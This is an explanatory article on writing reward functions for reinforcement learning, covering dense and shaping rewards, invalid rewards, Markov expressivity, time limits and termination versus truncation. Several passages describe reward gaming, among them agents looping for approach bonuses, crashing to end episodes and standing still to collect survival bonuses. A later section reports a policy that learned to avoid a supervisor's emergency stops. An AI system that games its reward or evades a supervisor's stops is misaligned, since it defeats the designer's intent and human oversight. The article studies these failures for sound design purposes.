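# Writing reward functions in practice: stating the task faithfully while keeping it learnable

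## Why one reward function ends up doing two jobs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the *reward*, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The rule that computes the reward is the *reward function*. A board game has an obvious rule, such as one point for a win, but a robot in a kitchen or a car in traffic has none, so a person has to write one.

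A reward function does two jobs. It defines the task, since training pushes the program only towards a high total reward, and it is the only feedback the program gets while it is still bad at the task. Most of the work of reward design comes from the conflict between these jobs. A function that describes the task faithfully may give an unskilled program nothing to learn from, and changing the function to help the program learn may slightly change the task.

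### The basic vocabulary

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that write reward functions automatically, explains its terms using a robot arm that must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The same example can illustrate the field's basic concepts.

The program that controls the arm is the *agent*. Everything else is the *environment*, which by convention includes the arm's motors as well as the cube and the table. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation that might include the joint angles and the positions of the gripper and cube, and picks an *action*, such as a voltage for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state and the reward function returns a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions from states is its *policy*. If the policy involves chance, it assigns a probability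 to each action.

An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting position to some end. In robosuite, a software package of simulated robot tasks, an episode of the cube-lifting task lasts 1,000 steps by default, at 20 steps a second, so the arm has 50 seconds. The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away, which is five seconds in the cube task, is multiplied by about 0.37. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a reward one second away is multiplied by about 0.01. The goal of training is the highest *expected* return, the average over everything that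 varies by chance between episodes, such as where the cube starts.

None of this describes how the agent learns. The environment and the reward function make up the problem, and the learning algorithm is one of many procedures for solving it. Each algorithm has *hyperparameters*, settings that a person fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the policy moves at each update. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues treat the discount factor as a hyperparameter because people choose it to make training workable, even though it formally belongs to the problem. They call the combination of algorithm, hyperparameters and environment a *learning context*, which is everything about a training run except the reward.

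### Two rewards for one cube

Before writing any reward, the designer needs a way to judge a finished arm. This is the *task metric*, which some papers call fitness. For the cube it is the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold. Run the trained arm ten times, count eight successful holds, and the task metric is 0.8. The arm may have collected a return of 40 or 4,000 during training and the figure would still be 0.8. (Ten trials is a small sample, incidentally. The standard error on that 0.8 is about 0.13.)

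The obvious reward is a success flag, which is 1 on the step when the arm completes the hold and 0 on every other step. If the flag can be 1 at most once per episode and $\gamma = 1$, the expected return is exactly the probability of success, which is the task metric. A *task reward* is one whose return equals the task metric or ranks behaviour the same way. The success flag is also *sparse*, meaning it is nonzero only on rare events.

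An untrained arm learns almost nothing from this reward. Its policy sends roughly random commands to the motors, and episode after episode ends with a return of 0. Learning algorithms make actions more probable when those actions preceded a better return than usual, so when every return is 0, the policy has no direction in which to improve. This lasts until random motion happens to complete the hold. If that happens once in ten episodes, the first success takes about ten episodes, but if it happens once in a million, the wait averages a million episodes, which at 50 seconds each is about nineteen months of arm time.

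The usual remedy is a *dense* reward, one that gives a signal on most steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the standard form for the cube, a sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + R_{\text{lift}} + R_{\text{hold}}$$

Designers mostly arrive at such sums by trial and error, and many public benchmarks include one. The reaching term provides the learning signal early in training. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, a simulated task in which an arm carries a cube to a target position, that term is $1 - \tanh(5d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. It is 0.24 at 20 centimetres and 0.54 at 10 centimetres. Two episodes that both fail to touch the cube can therefore have different returns, and the algorithm can favour the actions that brought the gripper closer.

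Robosuite's dense lifting reward illustrates the drawback of using one function both to define the task and to guide learning. On each step, the arm gets up to 1 for having its gripper near the cube, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 if the cube is off the table. The lifting reward recurs on every step that the cube is up, so holding needs no separate term. An arm that lifts the cube and keeps holding it earns 2.25 a step, or 2,250 over a 1,000-step episode. An arm that grasps the cube but never lifts it earns 1.25 a step, or about 1,250 over the episode, even though its task metric is zero. Someone who watched only the training return would see more than half the maximum and might well think the arm was making progress toward lifting the cube.

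That arm is earning less reward than it could, so further training might correct it. The problem is worse when the wrong behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the cube is so slippery that the arm's best lift works only half the time, and otherwise the cube shoots out of reach and the arm earns next to nothing for the rest of the episode. Lifting now averages about half of 2.25, or 1.125 a step, while gripping the cube on the table earns a certain 1.25. The arm that never lifts therefore earns more under the dense reward, although it scores 0 on the task metric and the arm that lifts scores 0.5. robosuite's sparse version, which gives 2.25 when the cube is up and nothing otherwise, ranks the two arms correctly. A reward whose optimal policy is not optimal for the task metric is an *invalid reward*, and a slippery cube makes the dense reward invalid even though its code is unchanged.

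The reaching and grasping terms are *shaping rewards*, which the designer adds only to help learning. The sum that the algorithm learns from is the *training reward*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, likewise describe shaping as a true reward plus a shaping reward, and warn that the boundary blurs when nobody has written down the true objective. In driving, much of the value of a trip depends on whether the car arrives, so feedback comes minutes or hours after the steering that led to it, and designers are strongly tempted to reward something more immediate.

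### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. Once these are two different things, one can ask which reward is best for a given fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the question as follows:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

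$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, $M$ is the environment, $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure, which takes a reward and turns out a trained policy, and $F$ is the task metric. In words: of all the rewards that the designer could write, choose one for which this learning procedure, in this environment, produces the policy that scores best on the task metric, on average over training runs. (The average matters because two runs with the same reward can end in different policies.)

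The formula does not use the training return to measure success. For the cube, the algorithm trains an arm on a candidate reward, somebody counts the holds, and that count is the candidate's score. The reward is a means of producing a good arm, and the size of its values does not count toward the score.

How well a reward works depends on the learning procedure, so "the best reward for lifting a cube" means little unless the algorithm and its settings are specified. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), whose *Eureka* system uses a language model to write reward code, point out that one reward can perform very differently under the same algorithm when only the hyperparameters change.

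If $\mathcal{A}_M$ always found the policy with the highest return, any task reward would solve the formula, because that policy would also have the highest task metric. Reward design would then only require stating the task correctly, and the success flag would be as good a reward for the cube as any. Shaping rewards are useful only because real algorithms start from bad policies and have limited time.

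The best reward for a limited learner can differ from the task metric, even in a toy world. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards for a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the metric counts the steps on which it is not hungry. Booth and colleagues report that the best reward the search found gave −0.05 when the creature was hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. This amounts to a small bonus for drinking, which the metric does not count.

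The formula can also rank a reward with a loophole best, if this algorithm never finds the loophole in the training time it has. The same reward may produce a much worse arm with a different algorithm or longer training.

### The tradeoff, and when it disappears

For the trained policy to score well, a training reward needs both agreement and learnability. Agreement means that policies with a higher return also have a higher task metric, at least near the top of the range. Learnability means that the algorithm can get from an untrained policy to one with a near-maximum return in the available training time. The success flag has agreement by construction, whatever the algorithm, but for the cube it tends to lack learnability. Each shaping term that a designer adds improves learnability but puts agreement at risk.

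When a sparse reward is learnable as it stands, there is no trade-off between stating the task faithfully and keeping it learnable. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which the agent gets −1 on every step until it reaches a goal and the episode ends. The return is minus the time taken, which is what someone who wants speed cares about. The paper counts this reward as sparse, even though it is nonzero on nearly every step, because it is the same number everywhere and so carries no information until the agent first reaches the goal. Policies that learned from it could beat policies that learned from dense rewards, even on the dense rewards' own measures. Using constant negative rewards, the researchers also trained controllers from camera images on four real robot platforms, from scratch, within two to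 three hours.

They found that an early sign of whether this would work was how often the untrained policy reached the goal by accident. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the same pattern in training video-generating models to solve puzzles. On mazes, where the model already had a decent success rate before training, a plain 0-or-1 reward for success was enough. On the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where it started near zero, the same reward gave little useful signal. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts within a group, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no signal. Whether a reward is too sparse therefore depends on both the reward and the starting policy. The same success flag might be enough for a robot arm that can already grasp but too sparse for a randomly initialized one.

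The other way out is a dense reward that measures the outcome exactly. If the designer wants the cube as high as possible when the episode ends, the reward on each step can be the height gained on that step, $h_{t+1} - h_t$. With $\gamma = 1$ the intermediate heights cancel and the return is $h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$, the quantity the designer wanted. Moving the cube up and down repeatedly earns nothing, because each drop cancels the reward from the rise. If the arm starts with the cube in its grip, this reward is both faithful and informative from the first step, but if it starts empty-handed, the reward is zero until the gripper first moves the cube. Exactness alone therefore does not make a reward learnable. Booth and colleagues also note that not every task metric has an equivalent step-by-step reward.

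If neither option is available, designers can still leave the reward alone and make the learner's search easier with better exploration methods, curricula that begin with easier versions of the task, or demonstrations of success. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a simulated arm that learned with the help of demonstrations stacked two blocks 99% of the time under a fully sparse, all-or-nothing reward. Hindsight experience replay, a strong method that reuses failed attempts as practice for other goals, managed 0% without demonstrations. The arm trained with demonstrations also stacked three blocks 99% of the time, but its success rate fell to 1% at four blocks, or 54% in a variant that could also start training episodes partway through a demonstration. When the researchers switched to a reward that went up each time a block reached its place,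 and kept the same test for success, the four-block rate rose to 91%, and to 73% for the variant.

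## Stating the task: what to achieve, not how

The standard advice on writing a task reward is to specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", as Sutton and Barto (2018) put it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook. Russell and Norvig give nearly the same rule for performance metrics in their textbook on artificial intelligence. Knox and colleagues, who quote both books, shorten it to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". For the cube, rewarding a completed hold measures an outcome, while rewarding the gripper for being near the cube suggests a method.

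Rewarding an agent for its method can go wrong because the agent can sacrifice the outcome to collect more of that reward. The textbook's example is a chess agent that earns reward for taking pieces and learns to take them even when that loses the game. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for any other result, and 0.1 for each captured piece. An agent that captures twelve pieces and loses earns 1.2, while one that captures a single piece on the way to a quick checkmate earns 1.1. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the agent would still give up as much as ten percentage points of its chance of winning for ten more captures.

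Methods also stop working when circumstances change. Knox and colleagues point out that one published driving reward, which penalizes lane changes, discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is behaving unpredictably. Even when the method is sound, the agent can't improve on it. Jaritz and colleagues trained cars in a racing game with a reward for staying near the middle of the track, and reported that the cars missed the best trajectories partly because they always tried to stay there.

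A designer who knows something useful about how to do the task can put that knowledge outside the reward function. Knox and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto recommend building it into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, which is its starting estimate of the return it can expect from each state. Training can then correct the advice if it turns out to be bad.

### Three rewards for one grid

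Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, works through the principle on a grid of cells. The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal cell. The designer wants it to get there in the shortest average time from any starting cell, and there is no discounting. Knox compares three rewards:

- a *step cost*, −1 for every move until the goal
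- an *approach bonus*, +1 for a move toward the goal and 0 for any other
- a *detour penalty*, 0 for a move toward the goal and −1 for any other

Here is what they pay for three walks that begin five cells from the goal.

| Walk | Step cost | Approach bonus | Detour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, 5 moves | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| One step back on the way, 7 moves | −7 | 6 | −1 |
| Back and forth for 100 moves, never arriving | −100 | 50 | −50 |

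Vasan and colleagues used a step cost as the reward for reaching goals. The return is minus the time taken, so maximizing it means reaching the goal as quickly as possible, which is the task as the designer stated it.

With the approach bonus, the return is the number of moves toward the goal. The best agent therefore steps away and back forever, because stepping away has no penalty and reaching the goal ends the episode. Discounting does not fix this. For an agent one cell from the goal, stepping in earns 1, while stepping away and back forever earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. That is more than 1 for any $\gamma$ above about 0.62, and about 50 at the common setting of 0.99.

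On an open grid, the best agent under the detour penalty walks straight to the goal, as it does under the step cost. Knox still calls the detour penalty misaligned, and asks what happens if somebody moves the goal, or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead there. Suppose the designer marked "up" as the right move in a cell where a wall blocks the way up, and the real route starts with a step sideways. An agent that pushes against the wall forever then gets a return of 0, the highest possible. With the step cost, the designer doesn't need to know the route. The agent loses 1 for every move, including each push against the wall, so it can learn for itself that taking a few extra moves to walk around is better.

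### Returns with a plain meaning

Knox advises designers to prefer rewards whose return they can put into words. The step cost gives the mean time to the goal, and a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise gives the probability of winning. In either case, the designer can judge whether that quantity is the one to maximize without training anything. By contrast, an arm in robosuite's lifting task can get a return of 1,250 either by gripping the cube on the table or by holding it in the air for about 555 steps and doing nothing for the rest.

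People tend to think about reward one moment at a time, and this makes such returns harder to arrive at than they look. Knox reports on a study in which expert practitioners wrote rewards for the creature that has to drink before it can eat. Of these experts, 83% simply ranked the creature's states by how desirable they were. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. As a ranking of moments this is perfectly sensible, but a return adds moments up. A creature that settles beside the water and never eats collects about 0.3 a step for as long as the episode lasts, and its task metric stays at zero. Whether a trip to the food pays better depends on how far away the food is, which the ranking ignores. (Knox wonders whether the word "reward" is itself part of the trouble.)

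Knox suggests a procedure for tasks with no ready-made reward of this kind. The designer picks the smallest set of outcomes that separates better results from worse ones, and finds a per-step version of each that adds up to the right total over an episode. The designer starts with a weighted sum of these as the reward, then adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, including gambles between them, as the designer would. Knox offers this only as a sketch and says that reward design has no established best practices yet.

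### Tasks with many attributes

A driving task is much harder to state than a gridworld task. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Some of these conflict, which makes them look like the terms about how to act that the principle rules out. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a crash.

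Fuel use differs from lane-centering because the owner pays for fuel. If an agent gives up a little of one real attribute for more of another, and the weights are right, the overall result is better. If it gives up real attributes for a shaping term, the result is only worse. One way to tell a real attribute from a shaping term is to imagine two trips that differ only in that one quantity. Anyone would choose the trip that used less fuel, but nobody would care which car stayed closer to the middle of its lane.

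The weights therefore matter a great deal. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the attributes can be added without tuning the weights. Some conversions already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life. At that rate, a burst of acceleration that lowers the risk of one death by one in a million is worth $11.60, far more than the fuel it burns, so charging for fuel in dollars would not stop the car from accelerating. Fines are also easy to convert, but time in court or prison is not, and Knox and colleagues knew of no work on driving that had optimized a reward in currency.

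Designers also make mistakes with real attributes, such as leaving one out. A reward for progress that ignores comfort gives a smooth trip and a violent one the same score, so nothing discourages the agent from braking and accelerating hard. An attribute may be missing because the designer took it for granted or because the system cannot measure it. Amodei and colleagues proposed a general penalty on the agent's impact on its surroundings for cases where nobody can list every relevant attribute, though Knox and colleagues warn that such a penalty shares some of the problems of shaping.

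The opposite error is counting something twice. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, both penalties cover damage to the agent's own car. $5,000 of bodywork may then count as $10,000, and the agent will protect its own car too much compared with other people's. Neither penalty can simply be deleted, because only the collision penalty covers injured people and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car, and then dropping the last part.

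Even an attribute that measures an outcome can measure it badly. The obvious reward for progress is the fraction of the route covered, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. Under this reward, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather use the one that cancels, and most passengers would probably agree.

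Jerk penalties are harder to classify. An example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a robot arm +1 for each object it places and a small penalty for jerky motion. If jerky motion wears out the motors or damages the objects, the penalty is part of the task. If the designer only suspects that smoother motion helps the arm place objects, it is a hint about how to do the task. The code is the same either way, so the designer has to record the reason for the penalty.

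### How people express objectives

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2025) tested how well people without AI expertise state an objective. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they had to write a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and a reward (a table of points for taking particular actions while particular facts hold) that would each produce the behaviour shown.

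Participants got 8 of 45 goals right and 21 of 45 rewards, though the researchers had expected goals to be easier. Their most frequent mistake with goals was to describe the procedure by including facts that had been true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" in a video that ends with the suitcase on the floor. When the researchers added animations that showed facts becoming false, a group of five participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. People still preferred goals, which 87% found easier to specify. A goal took 82 seconds on average, and a reward took 149. Participants also overspecified more often than they underspecified, which surprised the researchers.

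The study counted a reward as correct if its optimal behaviour matched the video. It used small deterministic worlds with six or seven facts and no way for the agent to get stuck in a loop, so it doesn't show that anyone can write a reward. Points for picking up the suitcase are harmless in those worlds, but if the agent could put the suitcase down and pick it up again for more points, the same table would have the same flaw as the approach bonus. The tendency to describe steps along the way seems the more important finding, though with groups this small it is only suggestive.

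### Tasks that no Markov reward can state

The usual kind of reward, a *Markov reward*, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Some tasks cannot be stated faithfully with such a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proves that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

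Their simplest proof uses two states and two actions. The designer accepts only the two policies that use a different action in each state. If both earn the maximum return, the two actions must be equally good in each state, since the policies choose different actions there. But then a policy that uses the same action in both states also earns the maximum, even though the designer wanted to exclude it. The same problem arises in a grid where the agent may travel in any direction as long as it never turns.

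When the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. They also gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm looks for a reward that gives them all the same return and gives a lower return to every other policy that differs from one of them by a single action. This requires a complete model of a finite environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and someone designing a reward for a robot arm has neither.

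When a Markov reward can't express a task, the state is often missing information. In the grid example, a penalty of 1 for each turn expresses the task exactly if the state includes the agent's previous direction. Similarly, if the state in the cube example contains only positions and joint angles, no Markov reward can depend on whether a two-second hold is complete, so the state needs a timer.

Adding to the state does not help with every objective. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on a result by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms. One requires that the designer can compare any two outcomes, which rules out values that a person regards as incommensurable. Another rules out some attitudes to risk, such as caring about rare disasters more than their effect on the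 average would justify. Designers can also write objectives in other ways, such as temporal logic or *reward machines*, which add a small memory to the reward so that it can track stages of a task. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and finds none that is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimize with current techniques.

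### Agents that do better on a different reward

The most direct challenge to the principle concerns limited agents. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that designers should often give such agents a reward that differs from the designer's goal. They tested this with a simulated bird on a small grid, where the designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. They handicapped the bird, searched for the reward that led it to eat the most worms, and compared that with rewarding it for each worm eaten.

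In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and could not remember which places it had already checked. In another, its location sensor gave the same reading for two cells inside a dark room. In a third, it had a faulty model of the wind from a giant fan. The table gives worms eaten per step. The last column shows a reference agent that copes with the handicap, either by keeping track of where it has looked or by avoiding the area that causes the problem.

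| Handicap | Random moves | Paid for worms | Best reward found | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm hidden, no memory | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

When the worm was hidden, the bird rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than one moving at random. The best reward for the bird put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency, a bonus that grows with the time since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it had not taken for a long time earned nearly seven times as much reward as eating a worm. This reward is absurd as a statement of the task, but it made the bird search the corridors systematically, which the bird could not work out how to do by planning.

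How much a tuned reward helps depends on how limited the agent is. Sorg and colleagues varied how many moves ahead a bird could plan. Tuning the reward made no difference at zero moves, when the bird acted at random anyway, or at eight or more, when it could plan a route to any worm. In between it helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra moves of planning. If they are right that unlimited agents in general gain nothing from a tuned reward, a reward tuned to a weak agent has to change as the agent improves.

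Their experiments also needed the plain task reward, because they used the number of worms eaten to choose among the other rewards. So the result is evidence against training on the task reward alone, but not against writing it down.

Sutton and Barto themselves use a method term. Their agent Dyna-Q+ learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined moves, each of which earns a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried that move for real. This prompts the agent to recheck old routes in case the environment has changed. The bonus applies only to imagined moves, so the reward from the environment does not change.

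## Choosing when an episode ends

Changing the rule that ends an episode can change the task, even if the reward formula stays the same. Under robosuite's dense lifting reward, an arm earns more over a fixed 1,000 steps by holding the cube up than by gripping it on the table (at most 2.25 a step against 1.25). Suppose a designer ends each episode as soon as the cube leaves the table, to save simulator time. An arm that lifts the cube on step 100 then collects at most 126, while an arm that grips it and never lifts collects about 1,250, so the best policy is now to leave the cube on the table.

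This happens because an agent earns nothing after an episode ends, which is worse than a stream of bonuses but better than a stream of penalties. Ending the episode therefore acts as a penalty when the reward is mostly positive and as a bonus when it is mostly negative.

### Crashing to save time

If a car gets −1 on every step until it reaches its destination, 50 steps away, driving there returns −50. If a crash gives −10 and ends the episode, crashing at once returns −10, so the best policy is to crash. If the car had to carry on after a crash, crashing first would return −60 and there would be no reason to crash.

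The designer can raise the crash penalty, but how large it must be depends on the length of the trip. If each step costs 1, a penalty of 60 makes a 50-step trip better than crashing immediately, but not a 100-step trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step costs can never add up to more than 100, so a crash penalty above 100 is enough even for endless driving.

An untrained car needs a bigger crash penalty than a good driver would, because the learning algorithm compares crashing with the car's own poor driving. If the car typically wanders for 1,000 steps before it arrives, then early in training, crashing with a penalty of 60 still scores better than driving on. A car that learns to crash right away gets little practice at anything else.

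### Scaling a reward and shifting it

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but adding a constant can change it. With no discounting, adding $b$ to the reward on every step adds $b$ times the episode length to the return, which changes the return more in long episodes than in short ones. Knox's condition for a harmless shift is that all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks that end at a goal or a failure usually don't.

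Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best behavior, as Knox's grid rewards show. The approach bonus is the detour penalty plus 1 on every move. With that change alone, the best agent on an open grid never reaches the goal instead of walking straight to it. Likewise, adding 2 to a step cost of −1 rewards the agent with +1 for every step it stays away from the goal.

Scaling the reward can affect learning even when it doesn't change the optimal policy. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier test of three reward scales on a simulated running robot. The earlier study had found an unscaled reward clearly best, but the repeat, which used a different implementation of the same algorithm, found the three scales about equal. Scaling does change the optimal policy for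 algorithms that add a bonus for random behaviour, because it changes the weight of the reward against that bonus.

Some methods of imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert, accidentally shift the reward. In adversarial imitation, a classifier estimates the probability $D$ that each step came from the expert, and the agent's reward is a function of $D$. Two common choices are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. If the classifier has learned nothing and gives $D = 0.5$ everywhere, the agent gets 0.69 per step with the first formula and −0.69 with the second. It then learns to prolong the episode in the first case and to end it quickly in the second, regardless of what the expert did.

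*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2019) traced this bias to how implementations handle the *absorbing state*, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They implicitly gave this state a reward of zero. The positive formula could therefore look good on tasks where the expert mainly avoids falling over, and do badly on tasks where the expert finishes the job and stops. The paper fixed this by also training the classifier on absorbing states, for both expert and agent, so that it learns a reward for having finished.

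### Termination and truncation

*Termination* is when an event in the task ends the episode, such as an arrival, a crash or a fall. *Truncation* is when the episode ends for an outside reason, usually a time limit. For example, researchers may stop a simulated walking robot after 1,000 steps, even though it hasn't fallen, because restarting it somewhere else gives it more varied experience.

Many learning algorithms need to know which kind of ending occurred. They keep a value function $\hat V(s)$, the running estimate of the return to expect from each state. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, they move $\hat V(s)$ toward a target $y$:

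$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma \hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

*Bootstrapping* means using the value estimate for the next state to improve the estimate for the current one. When an episode terminates, there is no future reward to estimate, so the target is the reward alone. When an episode is truncated, the agent could have kept collecting reward, so the target also includes the estimate for the final state to account for the steps that were not simulated.

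Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it never falls, every state has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The correct target is also $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$ at every step, including the last one before the time limit. A learner that treats the time limit as a termination sets the target for that last step to 1.

The robot usually can't observe how much time is left, so the same upright posture gets a target of 1 on the last step and a much larger one on every other step, and the estimate settles somewhere in between. If all the robot's states look alike, it settles at about 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps and at about 34 with a limit of 50. The error is largest for the states the agent tends to be in when time runs out, so it distorts comparisons between states. An error that lowered every state's estimate equally would do little harm.

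### What Pardo and colleagues found

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, reaching the limit is a termination, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input. If it isn't, reaching the limit is a truncation, and the algorithm should bootstrap.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three ways of handling a time limit on a small grid, with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying put gave 0, and episodes ended after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the closest goal when it had enough steps and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for three steps. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the goal worth 50,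 which is the best policy with no limit. The standard agent, which couldn't see the remaining time and treated the limit as a termination, always headed for the closest goal, even when it was too far away to reach, so its policy was wrong for both tasks.

The standard agent makes its mistake because bootstrapping passes value from cell to cell. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. From a cell farther away, one move in three is the last of its episode and has a target of −1, while the other two bootstrap from the next cell. The paper's formula gives estimates of at least 31, 20 and 12 for cells two, three and four moves from the larger goal. The agent can't cover four moves in a three-step episode, so the value of the farthest cell should be 0 if the other goal is also out of reach.

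Some tasks have no good policy unless the agent can see the time. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets a reward of 0 for waiting and 1 for jumping. Jumping lands it in a trap, where it gets −1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't see the time can do no better than never jumping.

The researchers then added the remaining time to the inputs of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks. This significantly improved its performance and stability. Standard PPO often kept pace at first and then levelled off, which they attributed to better agents surviving long enough to hit the time limit more often. Without discounting, standard PPO often diverged. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because it gained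 reward for the distance and lost none for falling. Standard PPO without discounting sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive.

Leaping into a fall is a bad strategy if the robot is supposed to keep going. For that task, the researchers trained Hopper on short episodes (the paper gives both 200 and 300 steps) and bootstrapped at the time limit. The resulting agent could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, enough for about one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than standard PPO.

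Mishandled time limits had also made *experience replay*, which trains on stored past steps, look bad. Zhang and Sutton had reported that it could severely hurt learning when the store was too large. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and the size of the store had almost no effect. Their explanation is that an agent runs out of time in different places as its behaviour changes, so old records of timeouts become misleading.

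### Deciding which kind of ending it is

A racing example in *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice between termination and truncation is part of the task statement. If a race of a fixed number of laps ends in termination, the best car may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If it ends in truncation, training favours a car that could go on racing, which is safer but slower over the laps that count. Termination suits a designer who wants the fastest race, while truncation suits one who is using a few laps as practice for longer drives.

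A supervisor can also interrupt an episode before any time limit is reached. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a supervisor who presses an emergency stop when an agent behaves badly. The method starts from an existing policy, gives −1 for each stop, and adds a term that keeps the new policy close to the old one. As a check on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the researchers set the reward to zero whether or not a stop occurred, so training should have left the policy unchanged. When they treated stops as terminations, the policy still changed to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode acted as a penalty because it cut off everything the agent could have collected afterwards, and this penalty outweighed the term meant to preserve the old policy.

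The researchers instead treat each stop as a truncation, so the target for a stopped step is $-1 + \gamma \hat V(s')$ rather than −1. The penalty for being stopped is then exactly the one the designer chose. Truncation is the right choice if a stop only expresses disapproval of the agent's behaviour, but termination is better if the stop stands for a disaster that would have ended the task.

### One signal or two

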